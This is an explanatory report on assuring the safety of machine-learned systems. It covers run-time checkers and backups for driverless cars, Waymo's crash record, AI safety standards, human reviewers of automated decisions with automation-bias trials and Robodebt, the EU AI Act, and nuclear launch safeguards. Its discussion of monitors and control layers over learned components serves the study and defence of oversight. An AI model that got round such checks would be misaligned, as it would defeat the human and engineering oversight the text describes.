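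Machine-learned components are hard to trust, partly because their robustness is hard to guarantee. A component is robust if small changes to an input do not change the output much. Bloomfield and Rushby report that methods for guaranteeing robustness work only for fairly simple networks, not for the object detector of a driverless car. Robustness is also not the most important property, since a detector that reports an empty road for every image is perfectly robust, but a car relying on it would kill people. Good training data is hard to guarantee too, because developers need so much of it that they often use another AI system to label it.

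The run-time assurance described earlier is the ideal case from the dependability perspective. For example, if an unmanned aircraft must stay within a fixed block of airspace, conventional navigation and guidance systems that use no machine learning can check a learned controller and take over from it.

Designers can sometimes change the task to make such a checker possible. A driverless shuttle bus needs sophisticated perception if it shares a road with pedestrians, but a simple obstacle sensor may be enough if it has its own fenced track.

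Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum, and do not claim that every system can follow their approach completely. They accept that evidence about the learned component still has value. They criticize the other strategy because its supporters often fail to work out how much harm a failure could do, and therefore how much confidence they need.

### When no simple checker can see the road

A checker for a car's steering and braking can be quite simple. Given the positions and speeds of everything nearby, it can use basic physics to calculate whether a manoeuvre leaves enough room to stop. In most designs, however, those positions come from learned perception software, and if that software misses a pedestrian, the checker approves a path that hits the pedestrian. No simple program can determine what the camera should have detected, so the perception software is much harder to check.

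Bloomfield and Rushby compare several arrangements of the parts. The table gives the main ones.

| Arrangement | Their assessment |
|---|---|
| Learned perception and learned driving software, with no checker | No strong claim is possible. |
| The same, with a checker that uses the same perception | Engineers can verify the checker's logic, but it misses whatever the perception misses. |
| The same, with several different perception systems that feed one picture of the road | A weak claim is possible. |
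| Any of these, with a conventional emergency backup that has its own simple sensing | A strong claim is possible if the backup covers the hazards and people can accept its interventions. |

Only the emergency backup supports a strong claim, and only under a demanding condition. The obvious candidate for this backup is automatic emergency braking, which the US road safety regulator will require on all new passenger cars and light trucks by September 2029. The American Automobile Association tested current versions, some of which also use learned perception, and found them somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but ineffective against vehicles crossing at an intersection.

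Gaps in coverage limit the benefit of a backup system, however reliable it is. Suppose a car's main system would cause a serious crash once every million miles, and the backup is designed to prevent 60 per cent of those crashes. If the backup fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, the rate falls to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.4006 crashes per million miles. A perfect backup would lower it to 0.4. For the backup to reduce the rate further, it would have to cover more kinds of crash.

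A backup can also act too readily. Braking suddenly for a drifting plastic bag annoys passengers and can cause a rear-end collision. Bloomfield and Rushby propose an intermediate layer that uses learned perception but drives more cautiously than the main system. In their example, the main system recognises an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, while the emergency backup would register only an obstruction and brake hard. The intermediate layer also treats the box as an obstruction, but early enough to change lanes. Nobody has to prove that this layer is reliable, because its purpose is to make emergency braking rare.

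Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest several backups, each for a narrow type of driving. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 13 metres to stop from 30 miles an hour and 51 metres from 60. Forward radar with emergency braking may therefore suit dense traffic, while a motorway needs longer-range sensing and a backup that slows the car gradually. A separate detector would select the right backup, and engineers would have to show that the detector is reliable too. Bloomfield and Rushby think the detector's task may be simple enough for them to do so, but the design is a proposal and they report no trial of it.

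### Cameras, radar and lidar

Many driverless cars carry cameras, radar and *lidar*, which measures distance with laser pulses. Because these sensors work on different physical principles, a manufacturer might hope they fail independently. If they did, and the camera and lidar channels each missed one pedestrian in 10,000, both would miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million encounters.

Cameras, lidar and radar have usefully different weaknesses. Darkness hampers a camera but not a lidar, and radar works well in fog that scatters light. But the software usually makes the channels less independent. Developers may train the camera and lidar networks on recordings of the same journeys, so an object missing from those recordings is new to both networks. One program also has to combine the results, and a fault in that program defeats all the sensors at once.

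On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. According to the accident record that Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce, the radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and the lidar 5.2 seconds before. The software labelled her a vehicle, then "other", then a vehicle again, and alternated between the two for about a second. In the last 2.6 seconds it labelled her a bicycle, then unknown, then a bicycle again. Because the label kept changing, the tracking program never determined where she was going.

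Each sensor had worked, so the system would have passed a test that counted only detections. The channels' shared weakness was the rule for combining them. Bloomfield and Rushby call this rule particularly poor, and they know of no way to provide strong assurance even for the better rules that they say developers now use.

Alternatively, the car's software can continuously predict what its sensors should register next. If a vehicle ahead suddenly vanishes from the readings, the software slows the car because something may be hiding that vehicle. Bloomfield and Rushby had in mind a June 2020 crash in Taiwan involving a Tesla. This approach uses information that is lost when each snapshot is considered separately, but the prediction can also be wrong, and it again relies on one program.

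There is evidence that combined perception systems are more reliable than their individual parts, but the size of the improvement in a given car is much harder to establish. Suppose a company logs a million encounters with pedestrians, and each of two channels misses one in 10,000. If the failures are independent, the company should expect 0.01 joint misses, so it will almost certainly record none. If one miss in ten has a shared cause, it should expect about ten. Recording ten joint misses would be good evidence against independence, but recording none would show only that the joint rate is below about three in a million, a limit 300 times the rate expected under independence.

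A manufacturer can use its logs to rule out a strong link between the sensors, but not to justify multiplying their failure probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby reach the same conclusion in general terms but give no measured joint failure rate for any car. Some scenes are hard for every channel, just as some inputs are hard for all separately written programs or all language models.

### What the rules allow

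Standards bodies have moved towards admitting learned components into safety functions, but most of the documents are advisory or unfinished. The TR 5469 report, published in January 2024, covers three uses of AI:

- as part of a safety function
- in equipment that a conventional safety function protects
- as a tool for developing safety functions

As a technical report, it gives information but sets no requirements. Its successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set some. The German standards body DIN, in its project entry *Artificial intelligence*, describes Part 1 as requirements for use with the existing functional safety standards. Part 3 contains worked examples and keeps the title *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. It was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

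The third edition of IEC 61508 will depend on that specification. A draft of Part 4, which IEC circulated for voting in February 2025, introduces three classes of software technology for AI. In effect, existing methods are adequate for class I, class II needs extra ones, and class III has no accepted set of methods. Under the draft scope of Part 1, IEC applies the standard as follows:

| Class | Treatment in the draft |
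|---|---|
| I | IEC 61508 applies. |
| II | IEC 61508 applies together with the extra requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. |
| III | Safety integrity levels (SILs) can apply to the hardware that runs the software, but the scope does not include the software itself. |

A manufacturer could therefore buy a SIL 3 computer, run a class III network on it and still have no SIL for the safety function. Manufacturers will have a commercial reason to argue that their networks belong to class II.

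The final text is still out for voting and may differ from the draft. Genorma lists the AI-related changes to Part 1 as a clarification of the scope and references to outside guidance. In IEC's summary (2026), the main changes to the part on software cover topics such as formal methods, software tools and repeat testing, and include no requirements for training a neural network.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on safety and AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (ISO/IEC/ITU, 2026), a list of proposed standards, shows that by February 2026 ISO had proposals for new versions of the specification in separate parts, one with definitions and one with general requirements.

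Aviation regulators have started with systems that leave a person in charge. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued a concept paper on machine learning that assists crews or shares tasks with them, leaving more autonomous systems for later. It then proposed specifications in late 2025. Until such rules are complete, applicants benefit most from designs in which a conventional monitor limits what the machine-learned component can do.

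From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will legally require an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", so manufacturers cannot certify these components themselves. It is debatable whether that phrase covers a network whose training ended before sale. The regulation also sets no failure probability that the components must meet.

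Nuclear regulators are the most cautious. The British, Canadian and American regulators published shared principles on AI in September 2024 as advice to the industry, not as licensing requirements. British regulators are still reluctant to accept a probability of failure on demand below 0.0001 for any computer-based system. Even that figure would be harder to reach with a learned component than with ordinary software.

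### What driverless cars have shown

Waymo runs taxis without a human driver in several American cities, and its fleet has produced by far the largest public record of a learned system in a safety-critical role. The fleet had driven 127 million fully autonomous miles by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). Waymo's city totals add up to about 221 million miles by March 2026, and the company's latest figure is 271.3 million by June. More than half of that distance was driven after September 2025.

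Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same areas, whoever was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row represents about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three crashes is a small sample, but even the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction is about 85 per cent.

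Waymo has an interest in the result, so an outside check matters. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) uses federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024. The institute's researchers removed duplicates and judged which crashes a person would normally have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers had. Injury crashes were 81 per cent less frequent, almost exactly Waymo's own figure for a longer period.

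Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers used judgement in choosing the crashes and relied on Waymo for the mileage. No other company publishes its driverless miles, so nobody can calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors. IIHS considers the federal reporting system too weak for continuous monitoring as fleets grow.

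Reporting differences might also exaggerate the benefit. Companies must report even minor injuries, while people leave about a third of injury crashes unreported. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and many older cars. An insurance study by Swiss Re with Waymo found that comparing only with newer cars reduced the benefit slightly, from 92 to 90 per cent fewer injury claims.

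The comparison is also limited to surface streets in cities with little snow. It leaves out motorways because Waymo has driven too little on them. The record reflects the whole service, including the remote staff who give the cars information in confusing situations and the company's choice of where to operate. The figures are therefore strong evidence about Waymo's taxis in those cities, but they do not give another manufacturer a PFD for the perception software.

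### Deaths are still too rare to compare

Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to compare fatal crashes. It includes them in its category of serious injury or death but does not publish them separately. A rate of ten deaths per billion miles would produce an average of 2.7 deaths in 271 million miles. The distance needed to show that the rate is no higher than ten per billion depends on how many deaths occur over that distance.

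| Deaths so far | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million |
| 1 | 474 million |
| 2 | 630 million |
| 3 | 775 million |

Waymo drove about 51 million miles from April to June 2026. At that pace, roughly 200 million miles a year, it would pass even the last of these figures by early 2029. The calculation is rough, because the national rate includes motorways and country roads, and Waymo advises against using it for city taxis. A fair comparison must also match the units. Crashes reported to American police involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so a fleet that counts each of its vehicles involved in a crash will look worse than it is when compared with a rate that counts crashes.

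Showing a death rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers would take at least 30 billion miles of driving, or about 150 years at the present pace. Experience on the road may soon provide enough evidence if society accepts driverless cars that are no worse than human drivers, or somewhat better. If society expects a safety record close to that of airliners, however, experience alone will not be enough, and Bloomfield and Rushby's case for conventional safeguards becomes much stronger.

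The crash record also counts against relying too much on simple safeguards. Over the distance Waymo drove, human drivers would have had an estimated 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, more than any other type of injury crash, while Waymo had 15. The tested emergency braking systems did nothing at intersections. A company that replaced sophisticated perception with a simpler, more easily verified system could injure more people even though its safety case improved.

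### New software, old miles

All these figures combine many versions of Waymo's software. Strictly, each update creates a new system whose failure rate nobody has measured. Waymo answers that safety researchers routinely combine versions, and even manufacturers, when they study a technology such as automatic braking. Combining versions is reasonable for estimating the programme's benefit so far, but it gives less assurance about the next release.

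An average crash rate can stay low even if one release is much worse than the others. If the latest version had driven 10 million of the 271 million miles and caused injury crashes at ten times the usual rate, its rate would be 6.7 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate. The combined rate would rise only from 0.67 to about 0.89 per million miles, still 76 per cent below that of human drivers.

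At the current pace, a release that runs on the whole fleet for one month covers about 17 million miles. Counting only those miles, the company could learn the following:

- For injury crashes, human drivers would have about 64 and a typical Waymo release about 11, so a month is plenty to tell them apart.
- For serious injuries, a month with no such crash would just show a rate below the human one, and a single crash would spoil the result.
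- For deaths, a month provides less than a tenth of the distance needed, even if none occurs.

A company can reuse some evidence from earlier versions if it can show that an update is unlikely to have made anything worse. Engineers can often trace which functions a change to conventional software affects, but retraining a network may alter its response to any scene, so the company has to rely on repeated tests and simulations. Waymo says it uses such tests and a safety case to decide whether to release a version, and afterwards uses the crash record to check that this process works.

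Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend counting *safety performance indicators*, minor violations that may warn of serious ones. A company might require its cars to keep a metre away from pedestrians and record every breach. If the cars recorded one breach every 10,000 miles, they would record about 1,700 a month, enough to reveal a 10 per cent increase. A rise after an update would be a good reason to withdraw it. A steady count would be weaker evidence that the update was safe, because a car does not record a breach if it never detects the pedestrian.

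## Automated decisions and the human reviewer as a safety layer

A system that makes decisions about people often has no safe state equivalent to closing the vessel's inlet, because either answer can cause harm. A benefits office that wrongly refuses a claim may leave a family without food, and wrongly accepting one spends public money on someone who isn't entitled to it. A triage program, which ranks hospital patients by urgency, can rank someone with a heart attack too low or give the last bed to someone who could have waited. Police software can point to an innocent person or overlook a dangerous one.

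### Two error rates

A PFD measures only failures to act. When unnecessary action is also dangerous, a requirement needs separate tolerable levels for the *false positive rate*, the chance that a system flags somebody it should leave alone, and the *false negative rate*, the chance that it fails to flag somebody it should.

A hypothetical benefits office checks 100,000 people a year, 5,000 of whom were overpaid. It decides to tolerate at most 50 wrongful debts and 1,000 missed overpayments.

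maximum false positive rate = 50 / 95,000 = 0.0005

maximum false negative rate = 1,000 / 5,000 = 0.2

The first limit is about 380 times stricter than the second, and a single accuracy figure would not show this. A program with a false positive rate of 1 per cent and a false negative rate of 10 per cent decides 98.5 per cent of cases correctly, but it would issue 950 wrongful debts, 19 times the limit. About one in six of its debt notices would be wrong.

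Making the program more cautious lowers the rate of wrongful debts but raises the rate of missed overpayments. Requiring two checks to agree before the office raises a debt has the same effect, as does designing a shutdown system to act only when both channels signal it to.

Some decisions can wait, unlike a triage nurse's ranking of a patient. A government that suspects an overpayment can look for better evidence before it demands repayment.

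### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used averaged income to raise debts against people on benefits, without waiting for better evidence. These people had to report their income every fortnight, while the tax office held yearly totals. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* describes how the Department of Human Services divided each yearly total by 26 and automatically raised a debt if the result did not match what the person had reported. About 526,000 people received debt notices.

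Income averaging works only for people who earn the same amount all year. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims a benefit for the other half. The yearly total is A$13,000, so the average is A$500 a fortnight. The program would calculate A$500 of unreported income for every fortnight on the benefit, although every report was correct. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on the scheme for the public inquiry, says in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging is unlikely to be accurate for students and people without standard full-time hours. This was a systematic fault, and the income patterns of people on benefits often triggered it.

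The royal commission into the Robodebt scheme reported in July 2023. It found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the income rules of the Social Security Act, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024).

At least five things could have acted as safety layers.

| Possible layer | Why it did not stop the scheme |
|---|---|
| Department staff | Their involvement varied between versions of the scheme, and they worked within its rules. |
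| The recipient's reply | The recipient had to disprove the debt. |
| Tribunals | They ruled against averaging many times, but each ruling settled one person's case. |
| Oversight agencies | They held several inquiries, and the scheme continued. |
| Public criticism | It was heavy by the end of 2016, and the scheme continued until November 2019. |

The staff were the least independent layer, because a clerk who correctly followed the automation's rules would reproduce the mistake. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's description of the automation as a set of business rules that allowed no departure from defined actions.

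Recipients had independent information because they knew what they had earned and when. But BTW Media points out that the scheme shifted the burden of proof to them, even though they kept a formal right of review. Someone who was ill, or who had thrown away old payslips, could easily fail to correct a wrong figure. The people most likely to receive a wrongful debt probably included many who were least able to dispute it.

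The tribunals that reviewed Robodebt decisions were independent and found the fault. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that numerous first-tier decisions struck down income averaging while the scheme kept running. These rulings did not trigger a shutdown, and the power to stop the scheme stayed with the government that ran it.

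*Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* recounts that in 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled the debts that relied on averaging. By then people had taken out loans to pay them, and the commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

The commission recommended giving people a clear way to challenge automated decisions and publishing the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. If they had been published, anyone who understood the benefit rules could have spotted the division by 26.

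### A reviewer who has seen the machine's answer

Organisations often have a person check each automated decision, and treat that person as a second channel. Suppose a program decides 1 per cent of cases wrongly, and a reviewer working alone would get 90 per cent of those cases right. If seeing the program's answer did not affect the reviewer's judgement, 0.1 per cent of all cases (0.01 × 0.1) would still be decided wrongly.

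But the reviewer does see the program's answer, and may find it persuasive. If the reviewer then catches only half of the errors, 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent, get through, which is five times the earlier figure. The reviewer's value depends on the chance of catching an error after seeing the program's answer, which a test of reviewers working alone does not measure.

A reviewer can also overturn correct answers. In this example, review removes errors from 0.5 per cent of cases. If the reviewer wrongly overturns more than about one correct answer in 200, the final decisions contain more errors than the program made by itself.

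Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, put both effects into one formula:

P(wrong decision) = P(machine right) × P(human wrong, given machine right) + P(machine wrong) × P(human wrong, given machine wrong)

They applied it to breast-cancer screening, where a computer aid marks suspicious areas on an X-ray and a specialist, called a reader, decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Their example covers only women who have cancer, so every wrong decision is a missed cancer. They invented the figures but chose them to be realistic in size.

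| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cancers | 90% | 10% |
| Aid fails to mark the cancer | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses it when the aid has marked it | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses it when the aid has not | 18% | 90% |

In total, 18.9 per cent of cancers go undetected. Making the aid ten times more reliable on the easy cancers lowers this only to 18.7 per cent, because readers find most of them whether or not the aid marks them. The same improvement on the difficult cancers, which are one-ninth as common, lowers it to 17.1 per cent. Even a perfect aid would leave 16.6 per cent undetected, because readers sometimes dismiss cancers that the aid marks.

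The gap between the last two rows is 50 percentage points for difficult cancers, but this does not prove that the aid sways readers. The group may include some cancers that both the aid and nearly all readers miss because they are hard to detect. Measuring the aid's influence requires comparing readers with and without it on the same cases.

### The mammography experiments

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), 20 British readers used a computer aid to examine X-rays from 60 women. Thirty of the women had cancer, and the researchers had chosen cases so that the aid missed 20 of the cancers. A different group of 19 readers then examined the same X-rays without the aid.

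| Correct decisions | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that the aid marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers where it marked only the wrong places | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers where it marked nothing | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy women with no marks | 94% | 88% |

When the aid marked nothing, readers who used it found fewer than half as many cancers as readers without it. Some of these cancers were probably invisible on the X-ray, but even excluding the six least visible, readers found 33 per cent with the aid and 54 per cent without it. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers took the absence of marks as reassurance. The aid usually put about two marks on each case, many of them irrelevant, so an unmarked X-ray seemed informative. The same reassurance may have helped readers clear healthy women, so it could reduce false alarms while increasing missed cancers.

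The experiment's designers acknowledge that they could not assign readers at random because they had not planned the second group. The readers with the aid also did 9 points worse on cancers that it marked correctly, where it should have helped. That difference was not statistically significant, but it suggests that these readers may have been slightly less skilled or more cautious about recalling women. Subtracting those 9 points from the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers would still leave a large effect of 16 points.

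Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed a trial that avoids this problem. Fifty readers each examined 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with the aid and once without, in random order. The original researchers had found no significant average effect. The reanalysis found that the average concealed two opposite effects:

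- The 44 less skilled readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers with the aid.
- The six most skilled readers found 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder cancers with it.

The second result is less certain than its size suggests. Its confidence interval runs from 3 to 26 points, and the researchers chose the dividing lines after looking at the data. They also identified the best readers from their unaided scores, and people selected for a high score tend to score lower when tested again. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this selection effect mattered much, because a reader's overall skill score was only weakly related to how many cancers they found unaided.

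Their data also show that the aid and the readers did worse on the same cancers. The aid marked 82 per cent of the easier ones but only 27 per cent of the harder ones, and the less skilled readers, working without the aid, found 90 and 29 per cent. If their misses were independent, the aid and a reader would both miss about 8 per cent of cancers. Allowing for the shared difficulty raises this to about 14 per cent, before counting any influence the aid has on the reader. Eckhardt and Lee described the same problem for separately written programs.

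### Trials with newer systems

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. Recent trials have measured it in doctors who use large language models.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult correct recommendations from ChatGPT, while the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted serious errors for three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

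The average understates the effect of a wrong answer because it includes three unaltered cases. If those cases were unaffected, the loss on the altered ones was about 28 points. The average also includes the participants who did not consult ChatGPT at all, about 30 per cent of the total according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. However, the trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors with wrong advice did worse than they would have done alone.

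In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors working in dermatology answer 16 questions each, then showed them an AI assistant's answers with sources and let them change their own. The assistant helped overall, raising accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. But in 17 of the 48 cases where the doctor had been right and the assistant was wrong, the doctor gave up the right answer.

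The cited sources accounted for much of the difference. Doctors who thought a source supported the wrong answer kept their own right answer in 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support. The numbers are small, and the doctors judged the support themselves, so some may have called a source supportive because the answer had already convinced them. Still, plausible citations probably make a system's mistakes harder to catch.

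The size of the effect varies widely between studies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, after ten correct ones had built up trust. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

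In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged tissue images with AI advice. They changed a right judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments and a wrong one to a right one in 29. Time pressure did not make changes from right to wrong more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), by contrast, reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations. Only 12 of those 120 met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. Pathologists may catch more errors when the evidence is in front of them and they know the task well.

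Reviewers can miss from a small minority of a machine's errors to most of them, depending on the task, so an organisation can't assume that a catch rate measured in another setting will apply to its own. There is also evidence that review adds little on average. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted the AI before or after forming their own opinion. Neither arrangement was clearly better than the AI alone.

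### Making the reviewer more independent

The simplest remedy is to have the reviewer decide first. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a proposal for radiologists to record their own reading before they see the AI's answer. This keeps the AI from influencing the first reading and makes disagreements visible. However, it takes as long as working without an AI, which removes much of the reason for buying one. It is also not enough by itself, since the dermatology doctors answered first and still abandoned correct answers. A third person could settle the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the AI.

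Warnings can help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial with 72 doctors, again with errors planted in three of six cases. One group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which combined the scores of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other.

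The planted errors probably made the warning look more effective than it would be in practice. The researchers inserted them by hand, so the three other models were not particularly likely to make the same ones. Language models share many of their natural mistakes, and a rating from similar models would be most likely to show green when ChatGPT made one of these shared mistakes.

An organisation can also test its reviewers by mixing cases in which the machine's answer is known to be wrong into the normal work. If reviewers catch 50 of 100 such cases, the true catch rate is probably between 40 and 60 per cent. The test cases need to resemble the machine's real errors, because obvious mistakes would make the reviewers look better than they are.

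### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human review of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to interpret and override the output, and must be aware of the danger of relying on it too much. *Article 15* requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use, and can use backup or fail-safe plans to make a system more robust.

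These duties were postponed and now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include decisions on public benefits and many police uses. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by existing safety laws, such as medical devices. *Article 14* of the EU AI Act lists both dates.

Neither article specifies how many errors reviewers must catch, so a company could comply with Article 14 without measuring this. On the evidence so far, the duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias is also weak protection, since the doctors in Pakistan still followed wrong advice after 20 hours of training.

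Article 14 also calls for a stop button, or something similar, that halts the system "in a safe state". This suits a machine tool, but halting a program that approves benefit claims leaves the claimants unpaid, so the operator would need staff who can take over the work.

The strictest rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. *Article 14* of the EU AI Act prohibits anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law, although these are among the settings where a wrong match does the most harm.

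Having two people check a match "separately" is a weaker condition than having them fail independently. The Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both people to belong to the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. Both also look at a match that the machine has already proposed. If each person independently catches half of the wrong matches, a quarter get past both. But suppose half of the wrong matches are close lookalikes, and each person catches 10 per cent of those and 90 per cent of the rest. Each person still catches half of the wrong matches overall, but 41 per cent get past both.

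Requiring two people to confirm each match also loses some correct matches. If each person wrongly rejects 5 per cent of correct matches, the pair may reject nearly 10 per cent, which matters if the system is used to find a missing child.

The Act might not have applied to Robodebt. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, and Robodebt estimated fortnightly income with such a rule, dividing annual income by 26.

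### Limits on accidental nuclear detonation

Nuclear weapons must meet two opposing requirements: they must work when a legitimate order comes, and they must never detonate otherwise. Ordinary safety engineering methods suit the second requirement while a weapon is in storage, because an inert weapon is safe.

The United States sets numerical limits on the chance that a nuclear weapon will detonate prematurely. According to an expert quoted in Live Science's *What stops nuclear weapons from accidentally detonating?*, the chance must not exceed one in a billion in normal conditions, or one in a million in abnormal ones such as a fire or an aircraft crash. The first limit covers a weapon's whole lifetime, and the second applies to each accident. If 4,000 weapons were each exactly at the first limit, the chance that any of them would ever detonate prematurely in normal conditions would be one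 in 250,000.

Nobody can demonstrate these figures by experience. No weapon has ever detonated by accident, as Rowan, in *A Perfect Record*, notes, but thirty serious accidents without a detonation would show only that the chance per accident is below about one in ten. Weaver, in *One in a Million Given the Accident*, lists testing, modelling, analysis and design features as the means of assurance. The argument relies heavily on simple passive design:

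- A barrier keeps electrical energy away from the detonators.
- The barrier opens only to a signal that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce.
- In a fire or crash, a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate fails before the barrier does.

Designers adopted these principles after accidents defeated several safeguards at once. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. The break-up resembled a deliberate drop closely enough that one bomb completed several of its arming steps. A government engineer who later reviewed the case concluded that one low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The same accident could defeat most of the safeguards, even though they had looked like separate layers.

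### Confirming an attack

A decision about whether to launch nuclear weapons has no safe state to fall back on, because launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war, while ignoring a real attack could leave a country unable to respond. The United States therefore looks for confirmation from two physically different types of sensor, a principle called *dual phenomenology*. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and ground radars detect the missiles in flight.

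Satellite and radar warning systems make different mistakes. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, apparently because sunlight had reflected off high clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm because he did not trust the new system and reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. Clouds would not have fooled a radar. In 1960, a new American radar in Greenland mistook the rising moon for an attack, but a satellite that detects rocket engines would not have made that mistake.

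Suppose each of two types of sensor produces one false alarm a year, lasting ten minutes (these figures are invented). If the alarms are independent, two will overlap about once in 26,000 years. But if one false alarm in 100 has a cause that affects both types, both will give a false alarm of an attack at the same time about once a century.

On 9 November 1979, a shared fault of this kind caused screens at the headquarters of North American air defence to show a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system downstream of the sensors, so having two types of sensor could not prevent the false warning. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly and learned that they had detected nothing.

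Requiring both satellites and radar to confirm an attack increases the chance of missing a real one. If each type of sensor detects a real attack 99 per cent of the time, both do so only about 98 per cent of the time. Radar also detects missiles later than satellites do, so waiting for it uses up several minutes of a flight that may last thirty, or far less for missiles from a nearby submarine. These drawbacks matter much less for a country whose own submarines would survive an attack, since it can wait before responding. Waiting is then close to a safe state, and the government can set a far stricter limit on false launches than on missed warnings.

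### Automating the launch decision

The main argument for automation is that people may not have enough time to respond. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *War on the Rocks* that faster missiles were giving the United States less time to respond, and proposed considering a system that could respond by itself. Supporters add that a guaranteed response would deter an enemy who might otherwise attack in the expectation of killing the leadership before it could act. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, Perimeter, for a similar reason. By most accounts, it could pass launch authority to officers in a protected bunker if nuclear explosions had occurred and contact with the leadership had failed.

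Perimeter suggests that a country can reduce the danger of losing its leaders without letting a machine launch on a warning. It reportedly waited for actual explosions, which are much harder to mistake than a satellite reading, and people made the final decision.

The strongest objection to an automatic launch system is that nobody could show it was safe enough. Suppose a government tolerates one mistaken launch in a million years, and a serious false alarm reaches the system once in ten years. The system can then launch in response to at most one false alarm in 100,000. Demonstrating this with 95 per cent confidence would require testing it on about 300,000 realistic false alarms without a mistaken launch. The historical record contains only a handful, and a simulation can include only the kinds that somebody has thought of. Few people would have listed a training exercise on the live screens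 or sunlight on clouds. An enemy, or a third country, might also create a false alarm deliberately.

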